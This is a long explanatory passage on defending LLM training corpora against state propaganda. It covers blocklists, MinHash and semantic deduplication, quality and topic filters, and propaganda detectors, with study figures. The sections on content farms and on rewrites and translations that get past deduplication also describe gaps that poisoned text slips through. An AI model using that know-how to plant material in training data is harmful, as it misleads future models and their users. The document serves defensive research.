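Alyukov and colleagues found no Pravda links from ChatGPT-4o or Gemini in their audit, but this result is harder to interpret. OpenAI and Google might have blocked the network's domains, or their search systems might equally have ranked the sites too low to be used.

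There is even less evidence about blocking in training data. A chatbot may avoid a propaganda claim because the claim was absent from its training data, or because better sources in that data contradicted it. Outsiders therefore can't reconstruct a developer's blocklist from its model's answers, and depend on the developer to disclose it. Publishing the full list would show the operators of a content farm which of their sites still get through. A developer could avoid most of that risk by disclosing only where its lists come from, how often it updates them and how much text they remove.

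### How listed text gets through

A list can only contain sites that someone has already identified. VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network more than a year after the network's first wave of new domains in 2022. Until then, a developer using the best available list would probably have let those sites through. The ban extends to new domains, but a filter can't block a domain until its name is on the list.

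The delay matters less for training than for retrieval. Someone building a corpus in 2026 can apply the 2026 list to pages archived in 2022 and remove sites that nobody suspected then. When a chatbot searches the web, it may retrieve pages from a domain registered last week, which may not be on any list yet. But a later list doesn't help a model that has already finished training.

A filter that blocks RT removes the original articles but leaves copies on other websites, like those that the Alliance for Securing Democracy found, unless it blocks those sites too.

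Some operations use a separate organisation as the second publisher. According to the Council of the EU, the BRICS Journalist Association spreads disinformation under the guise of independent journalism and has links to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the sanctioned outlet in the Demos audit. The two have different websites, so a blocklist with only the foundation's site misses the association's.

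Blocking is hardest when manipulative text appears on a legitimate site. The Council of the EU accuses Aleksey Shavrov, an officer in Russian military intelligence, of paying to have custom-made articles published in European media outlets through a hidden associate. A corpus builder can't drop a newspaper over one planted article, and may never learn which article was planted.

Honest publishers also carry the claims. DFRLab reported in March 2025 that Wikipedia articles and posts on X had cited the Pravda network. No developer would drop Wikipedia over a few bad references, because it is among the most useful sources a language model can learn from. A Wikipedia sentence that cites a propaganda article may repeat its claim in an encyclopedia's neutral tone, though it usually won't reproduce the whole article. News reports also quote propaganda to describe or refute it, and the Commission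 explicitly allows journalists to use extracts from banned outlets for that purpose.

### Measuring a list against the page itself

The dataset by Tonneau and colleagues gives a measure of how much this matters. They chose twenty recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt the EU. For each narrative, they wrote one neutral search query and one that assumed the narrative was true, and had both translated into nine languages. On 29 and 30 January 2024, programs that imitated human users sent the queries to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo from six countries.

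The searches returned 30,265 different pages from 7,191 domains, an average of about four pages per domain. Checking the most frequent sites by hand would therefore leave most domains unexamined.

Trained annotators then read a sample of the pages and judged whether each one supported the narrative behind its query. Two people judged each page, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 2,183 pages in the final dataset, 388 (18%) supported the narrative.

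The researchers next tested their merged blocklist as a predictor, classifying a page as supporting propaganda if its domain was on the list, regardless of the text. The list flagged 15% of the pages. Only 43% of the flagged pages supported the narrative (the list's precision), and the list flagged only 35% of the 388 supporting pages (its recall).

The usual way to combine these two numbers is the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low:

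F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The blocklist scored 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the language models that read the pages, scored 0.73, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.70. Even small classifiers trained on the annotators' labels scored about 0.5.

The blocklist classified about 80% of all pages correctly, which is worse than the roughly 82% that a filter would have classified correctly by flagging nothing.

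The list found 69% of the Russian-language supporting pages and 49% of the Ukrainian ones, but only 26% of the English and 4% of the German. It found 41% of the supporting pages on news sites, 22% of those on blogs and one of the 30 from research institutes.

The list did best on social media, where it caught ten of the twelve supporting pages, but it did so by blocking too broadly. Tonneau and colleagues matched registered domains, so the list must have included at least one entire platform, which would block everyone who posts there.

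The list missed 251 supporting pages, and 69% of these were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead. The researchers conclude that checking a page's source can't replace checking its content.

That conclusion is sound, but the score of 0.39 is a harsh measure of blocklists because the test covers a task they aren't designed for. The *taz* commentary is an opinion in a legitimate newspaper, and a corpus builder would be wrong to remove it. Other narratives in the set include the claims that the United States strives for global dominance and that European foreign policy has double standards. Many people with no sympathy for the Kremlin believe both. Even the annotators often struggled to tell whether a page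 endorsed a narrative or merely discussed it, and their agreement was only moderate.

The precision figure is harsh for a different reason, which is that the annotators judged each page against a single narrative. A page on a propaganda site that promoted some other falsehood counted as a false alarm, although a developer trying to remove that site would want to remove that page too.

The list was also rather old. One of its four sources dates from 2017 and another from 2019, and the searches took place before VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network. A current list would presumably catch more of the network's own pages, but it would still miss the copies on unlisted sites.

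## Removing repeated copies

Near-duplicate removal can catch copies that a blocklist misses, because it compares the text of pages, not their addresses. If a thousand sites carry the same article, it keeps one. The article still gets into the corpus, but the publisher gains little from the other 999 copies.

Corpus builders adopted deduplication to save computing power and to keep models from reciting their training text, not to block manipulation. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on deduplicated text showed a tenth as much memorisation as a model trained on the original text. Most of what the latter model recited was advertising.

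### How MinHash finds near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find. The software computes a hash of each document, a number that depends on the whole text, and drops any document whose hash it has already seen. But changing one comma changes the hash, so corpus builders need another method for copies that differ slightly. The usual one is MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, published the settings they used for FineWeb:

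1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of five words. "The town's tap water is safe to drink" contains four of them, and the 800-word water article contains 796.
2. Use a hash function to turn every sequence into an arbitrary-looking number, and keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions. The 112 smallest numbers are the document's signature.
4. Divide the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers.
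5. Match two documents if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.
6. Group the matching documents and keep one from each group at random. If A and B both match C, all three belong to one group, even if A and B don't match each other.

The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function assigns each sequence a number, and every sequence in either document is equally likely to get the smallest. The two documents therefore have the same smallest number with probability s, the chance that it belongs to a sequence they share.

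All eight numbers in a band agree with probability s^8, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^8. All 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s^8)^14. In general, for b bands of r hashes:

probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With FineWeb's settings, two documents with a similarity of 0.9 match 99.96% of the time, compared with 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 5% at 0.5.

The bands also save work, because the software only has to find documents with an identical band. Comparing every pair in a collection of a billion documents would take about 500 quadrillion comparisons. More hash functions would give a sharper cut-off. RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, used 9,000, but Penedo and colleagues judged that the savings from using fewer outweighed the extra uncertainty.

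Some developers add a second check. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses the same 14 bands of eight, then discards any match whose estimated similarity is below 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. These checks help keep pages that merely resemble each other from being removed, but a strict check also leaves more of the edited copies in the data.

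### A thousand versions of the water article

Suppose the factory's press office hires a content farm, which posts 1,000 versions of the water article at once. Some are exact copies. Others have light edits, such as eight changed words scattered through the text. Each changed word affects five sequences, so a lightly edited copy has a similarity of about 0.9 to the original. The farm also posts heavier edits, translations into ten languages, and complete rewrites that make the same claim.

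The table shows roughly what would remain if a corpus builder ran FineWeb's version of MinHash on all the pages together. The estimates account only for matches with the original, although edited copies could also match each other.

| Version | Pages posted | Similarity to the original | Chance of a match | Pages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 400 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Light edits | 200 | 0.9 | 99.96% | 0 |
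| Heavier edits | 100 | 0.75 | 77% | 23 |
| Partial rewrites | 100 | 0.5 | 5% | 95 |
| Translations, ten identical pages per language | 100 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 10 |
| Full rewrites | 100 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 100 |

The filter removes 771 of the 1,000 pages, including nearly all those that took the farm no effort to make. Most of the remaining pages are partial or full rewrites, which used to require paid writers but now require only a language model.

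Copies that escape removal can also reinforce one another. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that overlapping fragments of slightly different texts all contribute to a model's memorisation of the original.

Translations are the larger gap for a network like Pravda, which writes nothing itself but publishes for dozens of countries. Corpus builders often don't compare documents across languages. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), which documents a corpus of mainly Scandinavian text, gives the reason that near-duplicates are rarely in different languages. A translated story shares few word sequences with the original, but it still carries the same message.

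There is some evidence that large models process a translation as the same message as the original. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated how training on each of 1,000 English texts, and on their translations into Chinese, French and German, would change a model's weights. In small models, the direction of the change depended mostly on superficial features such as the language. In more capable models, a text and its translation pushed the weights in more similar directions than two unrelated English texts did. Ten translations may therefore affect a large model somewhat like ten copies, although the researchers measured only the weight changes, not the models' later output.

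### Comparing paragraphs

MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses a copied story that makes up a small part of a long page. The developers of TildeOpen used a tool called Onion, which checks for repetition paragraph by paragraph. Bergmanis and colleagues write that Onion splits each paragraph into five-word sequences and marks the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of those sequences have already appeared. If more than half of a document's paragraphs are duplicates, Onion marks the whole document as a duplicate.

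This is a stricter test than FineWeb's. Two equally long pages with a similarity of 0.5 share two-thirds of their sequences. If the farm's edits were spread evenly, Onion would therefore catch almost all the partial rewrites and heavier edits in the table, leaving about 111 pages instead of 229. The translations and full rewrites would still get through.

But Bergmanis and colleagues had too much English text to run Onion on it, so they relied on whatever deduplication the makers of their source corpora had done. For French and German, they ran Onion on each source corpus separately, so a story that appeared in two corpora could remain in both. These three languages supplied over a third of the model's training tokens.

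Developers commonly deduplicate each source separately. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) attributes this to simplicity and limited resources, and reports that deduplicating a trillion-token collection as a whole took 64 processor cores and 1.4 terabytes of memory. A large AI company can afford that, but a small developer may not have such a machine.

### Within each crawl or across all of them

Common Crawl revisits many pages, so its archive may contain a dozen copies of an article that stays online for years. A corpus builder can remove duplicates within each crawl, which leaves one copy per crawl, or across all crawls, which leaves one in total.

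Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across crawls would produce a better corpus. They deduplicated all 96 crawls then available, starting with the newest and comparing each older crawl with the newer ones. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. But models trained on a sample of this text scored little better on standard tests than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

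To find out why, the team trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 crawl and another on the text they had removed from it, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The removed text produced the better model, and the kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so removing every page with a later copy had left the old crawl with a larger share of junk.

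They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small groups can make models worse.

Deduplicating each crawl separately works against a farm that posts a thousand copies in a week, but it can keep many copies of a single page that stays online for ten years. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined, but only 58 million remained when they kept just the latest version of each web address. Nearly all of the reduction came from FineWeb, the English corpus, which fell from 79 million to 21 million articles. FineWeb2, the multilingual corpus, had already been deduplicated across crawls and fell only from 39 million to 37 million.

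In a check of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% were identical, and the others differed only in details such as headers and page layout. Since comparing addresses doesn't detect copies at different addresses, the number of distinct articles is probably below 58 million.

An English state media article appears almost four times on average, but this doesn't seem to give state media an advantage over other publishers. When Penedo and colleagues tried keeping only one document per address across all of FineWeb, they lost 71.5% of its tokens, close to the 73% drop in English state media articles.

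Other developers compare across crawls. For the open model Olmo 3, developers first removed exact copies within each of 104 crawls, which cut the collection by 24%, and then across all the crawls, which cut the remainder by another 43% (*Olmo 3*, 2025). To remove near-copies, they divided the remaining 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts, or shards, and ran MinHash on each separately. If the farm's lightly edited versions were scattered over the shards at random, up to 32 of them could survive instead of one. *DataComp-LM* (2024) rebuilt RefinedWeb using 16 shards and reports that comparing all the documents at once would have removed another 45%.

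Some corpus builders also put copies back. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) deduplicated each language across all crawls but recorded how many copies of each surviving page they had found. Their quality filters rejected a smaller share of moderately copied pages than of unique or very heavily copied ones. They therefore repeated pages up to ten times if their copy counts had the lowest rejection rates, and included pages only once if their copy counts had above-average rejection rates. This improved their models.

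*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which documents a corpus of European Portuguese, describes optional weights that rise with the number of copies, up to a cap for very large groups that look like spam. With such weights, a thousand copies no longer count as one. The cap limits what a huge campaign can gain, but a smaller one with a few dozen copies could still outweigh a single honest page.

### Removing duplicates by meaning

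The 100 full rewrites of the water article get past every method described so far because they share almost no word sequences. To catch them, a corpus builder has to compare meanings. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a model for text about manufacturing, uses an established method called SemDeDup. A small language model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then groups the embeddings into clusters and, within each cluster, drops documents that are too close to another one. Together with MinHash, this removed about 80% of the project's documents.

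Meaning-based removal normally follows MinHash, which removes literal copies with less computation. *FOLD* (2026), which presents a faster way to find literal near-copies in growing collections, describes the two approaches as complementary. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports finding groups of up to hundreds of thousands of redundant documents even after removing literal near-copies.

The computing required depends on how well the embedding model captures a text's meaning. *SemHash-LLM* (2026) describes running a full-scale language model over billions of documents as computationally intractable, and proposes training a smaller model to imitate one. A much faster option, a software library called SemHash, processed 1.8 million Wikipedia records in 83 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). At that speed, Olmo 3's 12.7 billion documents would take about a week,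 though this is optimistic because web pages are often longer and searching a larger collection takes more time. Kazdan and colleagues used a model between these extremes, with 300 million parameters, to embed 192 million documents.

The greater harm may be the loss of legitimate text. Documents about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they disagree, so a filter might treat the chemist's warning about lead as a duplicate of the factory's reassurance. CuraWeb's makers worried about removing too much, so they replaced the usual fixed cut-off with a weighted vote in borderline cases. Kazdan and colleagues also found that, in samples of more than about ten million documents, each document's nearest neighbour was closer in meaning than the trend in smaller samples had predicted. A fixed cut-off would therefore remove a larger share of documents from a larger corpus.

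Removing all repetition of meaning can also discard evidence. If 100 chemists independently test the water and report that it contains lead, a filter that reduced their reports to one would give the factory's single denial equal weight. Ideally, a filter would remove the farm's 100 rewrites and keep the chemists' 100 reports, but it can't distinguish them by similarity of meaning alone.

### Who else loses copies

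Removing duplicates usually harms honest publishers less than blocking their sites, because one copy of the text remains. They lose the emphasis that repetition would have given it, and sometimes the version they would have chosen. FineWeb picks which copy remains at random, so the original is no more likely to be kept than any other copy. *K2-V2* (2025), by contrast, describes a corpus that favours documents from curated collections over web pages, and newer documents over older ones.

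News agencies are among the most affected, since newspapers reprint their reports with small changes. Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, built a corpus from Armenian news sites and removed 22% of the articles as exact or near-copies. They used the same bands as FineWeb, which catch most pairs once their similarity reaches about 0.72. They write that a standard cut-off of 0.8 would miss most reprints. Any setting low enough to catch a content farm's edited copies will therefore also catch a good deal of ordinary journalism. In the 2021 work on memorisation, the filter marked 97% of the pages from one military news blog as near-duplicates.

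Scripture and legal text also appear in many documents. *Institutional Books* (2026), an analysis of digitised books, found legal, classical and liturgical passages quoted word for word in scholarly works in many languages. In 70% of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, most documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, so removing repeated scripture could delete much of the little text available in a small language. Filters that look for repeated passages could also remove software licences. Olmo 3's developers searched for recurring stretches of 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, and many standard licences are longer than that.

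Filters can also match documents that aren't copies. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, a different deduplication method, wrongly grouped long documents together, so the project stopped using it on anything over 6,000 characters. Beam's developers say they accept some false positives to run faster and catch more duplicates.

Public notices are especially vulnerable to removal because their wording stays the same while the facts change. Before comparing articles, Arakelyan and colleagues replaced every digit with a zero, which helps match reprints that differ only in a date or a price. If a corpus builder did this to the town's annual water reports, two reports with the same wording but different lead readings would look identical, and the filter might keep only the older one.

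## Judging documents by quality, topic and message

Blocklists check where a page came from, and near-duplicate removal compares it with other pages. A third group of filters examines the document's text. The crudest count characters, others score the writing or sort documents by subject, and the most ambitious are designed to recognise propaganda. Filters make more mistakes the closer they come to detecting what a defender wants to remove.

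### Rules about form

The developers of TildeOpen, the Latvian model whose blocklists included the Pravda network, also applied simple rules to the text. Bergmanis and colleagues removed every document that crossed any of these thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold for removal |
|---|---|
| Length | Under 50 words |
| Punctuation, as a share of all characters | Under 1.2% or over 8% |
| Capital letters, as a share of all characters | Over 23% |
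| Digits, as a share of all characters | Over 11% |
| One-letter words, as a share of all words | Over 22% |
| Stop words (very common words like "the" and "of"), as a share of all words | Under 8% |
| Average word length | Over 1.44 times the overall average |

Such rules catch obvious junk. A list of search keywords, for instance, has hardly any stop words, and a page of prices is full of digits. The rules also take little compute, and anyone can see afterwards why a document failed.

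These filters also remove some useful text. If the chemist posts her lead readings street by street, digits may well make up more than 11% of the page. An urgent 40-word warning not to drink the water would be too short to pass.

The factory's article would pass these rules, as would almost anything by a competent writer or a modern language model. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, notes that such rules do not remove grammatical but worthless text, such as gambling promotions, advertising and pages written for search engines. To remove that text, the model's developers needed a filter that learns from examples.

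### How a quality classifier works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a small set of good documents and a large sample of ordinary web pages.
2. Convert each document into an embedding.
3. Train a classifier on equal numbers of documents from the two sets, so that it learns to tell them apart.
4. Give every document in the corpus a score between 0 and 1, which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the document came from the good set.
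5. Keep the highest-scoring fraction, such as the top 10%, and drop the rest.

For an ideal classifier, the score of a document x would be:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is the probability of finding a document like x among the good examples, and p_web(x) is the probability of finding one among ordinary web pages. If documents like x are three times as common among the good examples as on the web, x scores 0.75.

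This formula doesn't account for truth or motive, so a false article scores as high as a true one if it resembles the good examples equally well. The factory's press office employs professional writers, so its articles might even outscore the chemist's.

Quality classifiers produce better models. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections of web text, and accuracy on school science questions generally rose. But the strictest selections often made the models worse at predicting text from the good set. The researchers conclude that the classifier helps mainly by removing bad text, and that the text it keeps doesn't necessarily resemble the good set as a whole.

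The researchers also tested whether the score measures quality in a deeper sense. If one collection of text really is cleaner than another, a model trained on it might predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly happened when the researchers made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not happen consistently when they compared collections that the classifier had ranked. They infer that the classifier's score measures something close to similarity in style or subject.

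### What counts as good

The choice of examples therefore matters a lot. *Olmo 3* reports that its good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, which consist largely of instructions or questions with a language model's responses, and from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text.

The first and last of these collections come from an earlier classifier, DCLM-fastText. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's good examples are mostly instructions and questions with answers, with little encyclopedic or book-like prose. A high score from such a classifier means roughly that a page reads like a helpful answer. Many honest pages read that way, but so do product pages that a company has rewritten for GEO.

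Olmo 3's developers sorted the documents into 24 topics, one of which was politics, and divided each topic into 20 equal tiers by quality score. They then mixed the final corpus from these 480 groups instead of applying a single cut-off to all the documents. An article about politics is ranked only against other articles about politics, so a preference for, say, scientific prose can't remove a whole subject from the corpus.

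FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. A large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5, and a small classifier learned to imitate its ratings. The usual cut-off is 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this classifier and two similar ones on 100,000 web pages. They had a language model change the presentation of each page while keeping the information, then scored both versions.

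All three classifiers gave the new versions higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages reached the cut-off only after the change of style. The rewriting model may also have altered some of the content, so these figures are approximate.

The large model that supplied the ratings is part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, and the people's ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages where the change of style made an unusually large difference.

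In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such filters single out manipulation. They ran simulated planted text through the rules, language check and quality classifier used for Olmo 3's corpus. About 5.5% of the pages with planted text survived, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with ordinary readers' comments. The filters removed over 90% of both kinds of page but barely distinguished between them.

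### Speed and small languages

A corpus builder has to score billions of documents, and the most accurate classifiers are too slow for that. MoganBert-TR's developers found no ready-made quality classifier for Turkish, so they built their own. Their first attempt threw out legitimate short texts. They then had a large language model score about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5 and trained two classifiers on the scores. The faster classifier matched the large model's score 54% of the time, and the slower one 71%. The slower one was within one point in 94% of cases, but it processed only 96.5 documents per second, so a billion documents would take four months.

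They solved this by having the slow classifier decide whether to keep or discard about 480,000 documents, then training a fast classifier on those decisions. On new documents, the fast classifier agreed with the slow one 94.4% of the time, and it would take about 31 hours to process a billion documents. The agreement rate measures how closely the fast classifier copies the slow one, including its mistakes, rather than how often either makes the right decision.

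Strict filtering is also less practical in languages with less text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes how researchers trained models on the top-scoring part of FineWeb2. When they kept only 10% of the Arabic documents, they had to repeat the remaining text ten times to have enough for training. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, so the problem would be worse for most languages.

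### Removing whole topics

If a quality classifier can't recognise propaganda, a developer can remove documents on the subjects where propaganda is most common. TildeOpen's developers did this to deal with anti-Ukrainian material that their blocklists had missed in their Russian text.

Bergmanis and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. A group that contains "goal", "match" and "coach", for example, evidently represents football. LDA needs no labelled examples, but someone has to interpret the groups. The researchers divided the Russian documents into 200 clusters and removed the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, but Russian remained the fifth-largest human language in the corpus, with 77.5 billion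 tokens.

Bergmanis and colleagues justify the filter by the legal situation in Russia, where most Russian-language web text originates. Since March 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine. Another law, passed that December, extended the restrictions on what the state calls LGBT propaganda. Russian text on these subjects overrepresents the state's position because people who disagree risk prosecution. A model trained on this text might present that position as widely shared when dissent has been suppressed. The researchers consider the other languages in their corpus different because people who write in them can express a range of views.

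This argument is stronger than the usual case for removing propaganda because it doesn't depend on anyone judging individual documents. The text as a whole only has to be lopsided, and the criminal code makes that very likely.

However, the filter removes much more than the argument justifies. The laws can't explain a bias in text from before 2022, and they don't silence Russian speakers in Riga or Berlin. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet based in Latvia, covers the war extensively, and a filter for war and geopolitics would remove its reports along with the Kremlin's. Removing history would exclude accounts of Stalin's purges as well as official myths about them.

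The filter is also too narrow because it applies only to Russian text, while the Pravda network publishes for dozens of countries. It will miss a pro-Kremlin article in German on a site that no blocklist includes.

Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy filtering may weaken the model's understanding of Russian society and culture, for example by removing forum discussions. They also expect some contamination to remain. If the filter removes most Russian documents about the war, the few that slip through could have more influence because they will face less competition from other Russian text, much as a propaganda article does when it fills a data void. The model may make up for this with what it has learned about the war from text in other languages, but nobody has tested this.

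As with the blocklists, the developers did not measure the filter's effect, because a second full-size model would have cost too much. They say they ran no bias tests because most standard tests exist only in English and none cover Latvian or Lithuanian. Translating American tests wouldn't help much, because stereotypes and political disputes differ between countries.

A smaller experiment would have been possible. The models in the study by Nait Saada and colleagues were little more than a hundredth the size of TildeOpen. Comparing two models of that size, one trained with the removed documents and one without, could at least show whether the filter changes the probability a model assigns to a pro-Kremlin sentence relative to its opposite.

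### Classifiers for propaganda

If a classifier could recognise propaganda by its message, developers would not need to remove whole subjects. Tonneau and colleagues built their SWARM dataset to test whether models can do this. They gave each model a web page and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology, and asked it to decide whether the page supported a "yes".

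The pages were in Arabic, English, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. Three small classifiers were trained on the annotators' labels, while four general-purpose language models received only written instructions with an example. The table shows all seven models' results on the 2,183 pages in their original languages. The final column, calculated from the others, gives the share of non-supporting pages that each model wrongly flagged.

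| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 25% |
| XLM-R | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 20% |
| SetFit | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 15% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 5% |

Only the small classifiers need little enough compute to run on an entire web corpus, and they performed worst. The comparison is a little unfair, because they were trained on just 388 supporting pages in nine languages and processed only the first 512 tokens of each page. When the researchers limited the two Qwen models to 512 tokens as well, those models' F1 scores fell by no more than 0.03, so the small classifiers probably did worse mainly because they had too few examples. A developer could try what worked for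 Turkish and have a large model label hundreds of thousands of pages to train a small one.

Translating the pages into English changed every model's score by 0.02 or less. Performance varied between languages. On the translated pages, GPT-5.4 scored 0.82 for Russian but 0.60 for Portuguese. Hindi had just 17 supporting pages, so its scores are unreliable.

The smaller language models often flagged a page just because it discussed the subject of a narrative. This happened most with the question of whether Russia protects children from "gay propaganda", which a news report can cover in detail without taking the Kremlin's side. The models also missed some pages that only implied support for a narrative, especially pages about the Russian economy.

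People made similar mistakes. Two annotators disagreed on 16% of the pages, and in 62% of those cases a third annotator decided that the page did not support the narrative. Annotators rarely disagreed about concrete claims (4% for the claim that the Ukrainian army is weak because of homosexuals in its ranks) but often disagreed about matters of interpretation (25% for the claim that the Russian economy can prosper despite sanctions). A classifier might therefore do better if its developer restricted it to specific falsehoods, which a corpus builder also has the best reason to remove.

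The labels record whether a page supports a narrative, regardless of whether the narrative is true. Annotators were instructed to count a page as support if it quoted Russian officials without context or counterargument, as many hurried but honest news reports do.

*When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports a much higher score for propaganda detection, an F1 of 0.98 for a classifier that distinguishes propaganda articles from other articles. Its developers combined two datasets, one with 350 propaganda articles and only 13 others, and a second with 135 propaganda articles and 346 others. A classifier could therefore get 82% of the articles right by recognising which dataset each came from. The second dataset also has automatic labels, which Tonneau and colleagues say are based on each outlet's reputation. Such a classifier may learn how certain outlets write, and there is no reason to expect it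 to score 0.98 on pages from other outlets.

Another approach is to detect persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and name-calling. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) reports that the best model reached an average F1 score of about 0.64 at naming the technique in passages that annotators had already marked. Even a perfect detector would be a poor filter for propaganda, because honest campaigners, columnists and preachers use loaded language too, and the chemist might well use it if the factory had poisoned her neighbours.

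### Detecting machine-written text

Content farms increasingly rely on language models, so a developer might also consider removing all machine-written text. Detectors check for statistical signs of it, such as unusually predictable word choices.

Early detectors of machine-written text were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy. In the company's own tests, it had caught only 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Later detectors can do better, but any accuracy figure applies only to the languages, writing styles and models tested. It may not hold for a corpus, which contains all sorts of text, or for the new language models that come out every few weeks.

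Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would give little indication of whether a document is honest, though it would give some indication of how cheaply the publisher can produce text. The chemist may have asked a chatbot to tidy up her article, while much of what the Pravda network publishes is copied from Telegram posts that people may have written themselves.

Developers also want some machine-written text. Olmo 3's quality classifier learned from chatbot responses as examples of good writing, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz mention earlier projects that had a model rewrite web pages to improve them before training. A developer who does this has little reason to reject text only because a machine wrote it.

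### Why false positives outnumber hits

When the text they are looking for is rare, all of these classifiers can flag more innocent documents than planted ones. Suppose a hypothetical corpus of a million documents contains 2,000 planted ones, or 0.2%. A filter that catches 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is far better than any model managed in the SWARM test, would flag 1,800 planted documents and 9,980 innocent ones.

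- The filter catches 1,800 planted documents and misses 200.
- It also flags 1% of the 998,000 legitimate documents, which makes 9,980 false positives.
- Of the 11,780 documents it flags, only 15% are planted.

The filter wrongly flags only a small share of legitimate documents, but there are 499 of them for every planted one. At GPT-5.4's rates from the SWARM test, the filter would catch 70% of the planted documents (1,400) and wrongly flag 5% of the legitimate ones (49,900). The second figure is probably too high, because the SWARM pages all came from searches about the narratives. Most web pages are about other subjects and would be harder to mistake for propaganda.

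The developer may not mind either result. In the invented example, the filter cuts the planted share of the corpus from 0.2% to 0.02% and removes 1% of the legitimate documents. Corpus builders routinely discard far more than that for bad formatting or dull prose. They would have more reason to worry if they used the flags for another purpose, such as blocklisting sites, because 85% of the flagged documents would be legitimate.

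A second model can help by rechecking the 11,780 flagged documents, even if it is too slow to check the full million. If it had the same error rates as the first filter and its mistakes were unrelated, it would also flag 1,620 planted documents and only about 100 legitimate ones. In practice, the mistakes would be related, because documents that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for another.

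### Who bears the false positives

Filters tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of text, so the 9,980 false positives are probably not a random sample of the corpus. Hardly anyone would notice the loss of a random sample that size.

*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites research which found that quality classifiers may remove good text in dialects, colloquial language and the speech of particular social groups. A likely cause is the choice of good examples used to train them. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora, reports that the filter for Google's PaLM model used Wikipedia, books and selected web pages as its good examples. People rarely write encyclopedias in dialect, so a classifier trained on them can easily learn to treat dialect as a sign of poor quality.

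Speakers of small languages face a similar risk. There may be no classifier for their language, or only a new one that nobody has checked carefully. Because less text exists in these languages, each legitimate document that a classifier removes is a larger share of the total.

Propaganda classifiers also wrongly flag people who quote propaganda to refute it. A fact-check of the story about Pentagon laboratories in Armenia has to repeat the story, so it contains most of the words and names that a classifier would associate with the story. A topic filter is even stricter, because it removes both the claim and the rebuttal.

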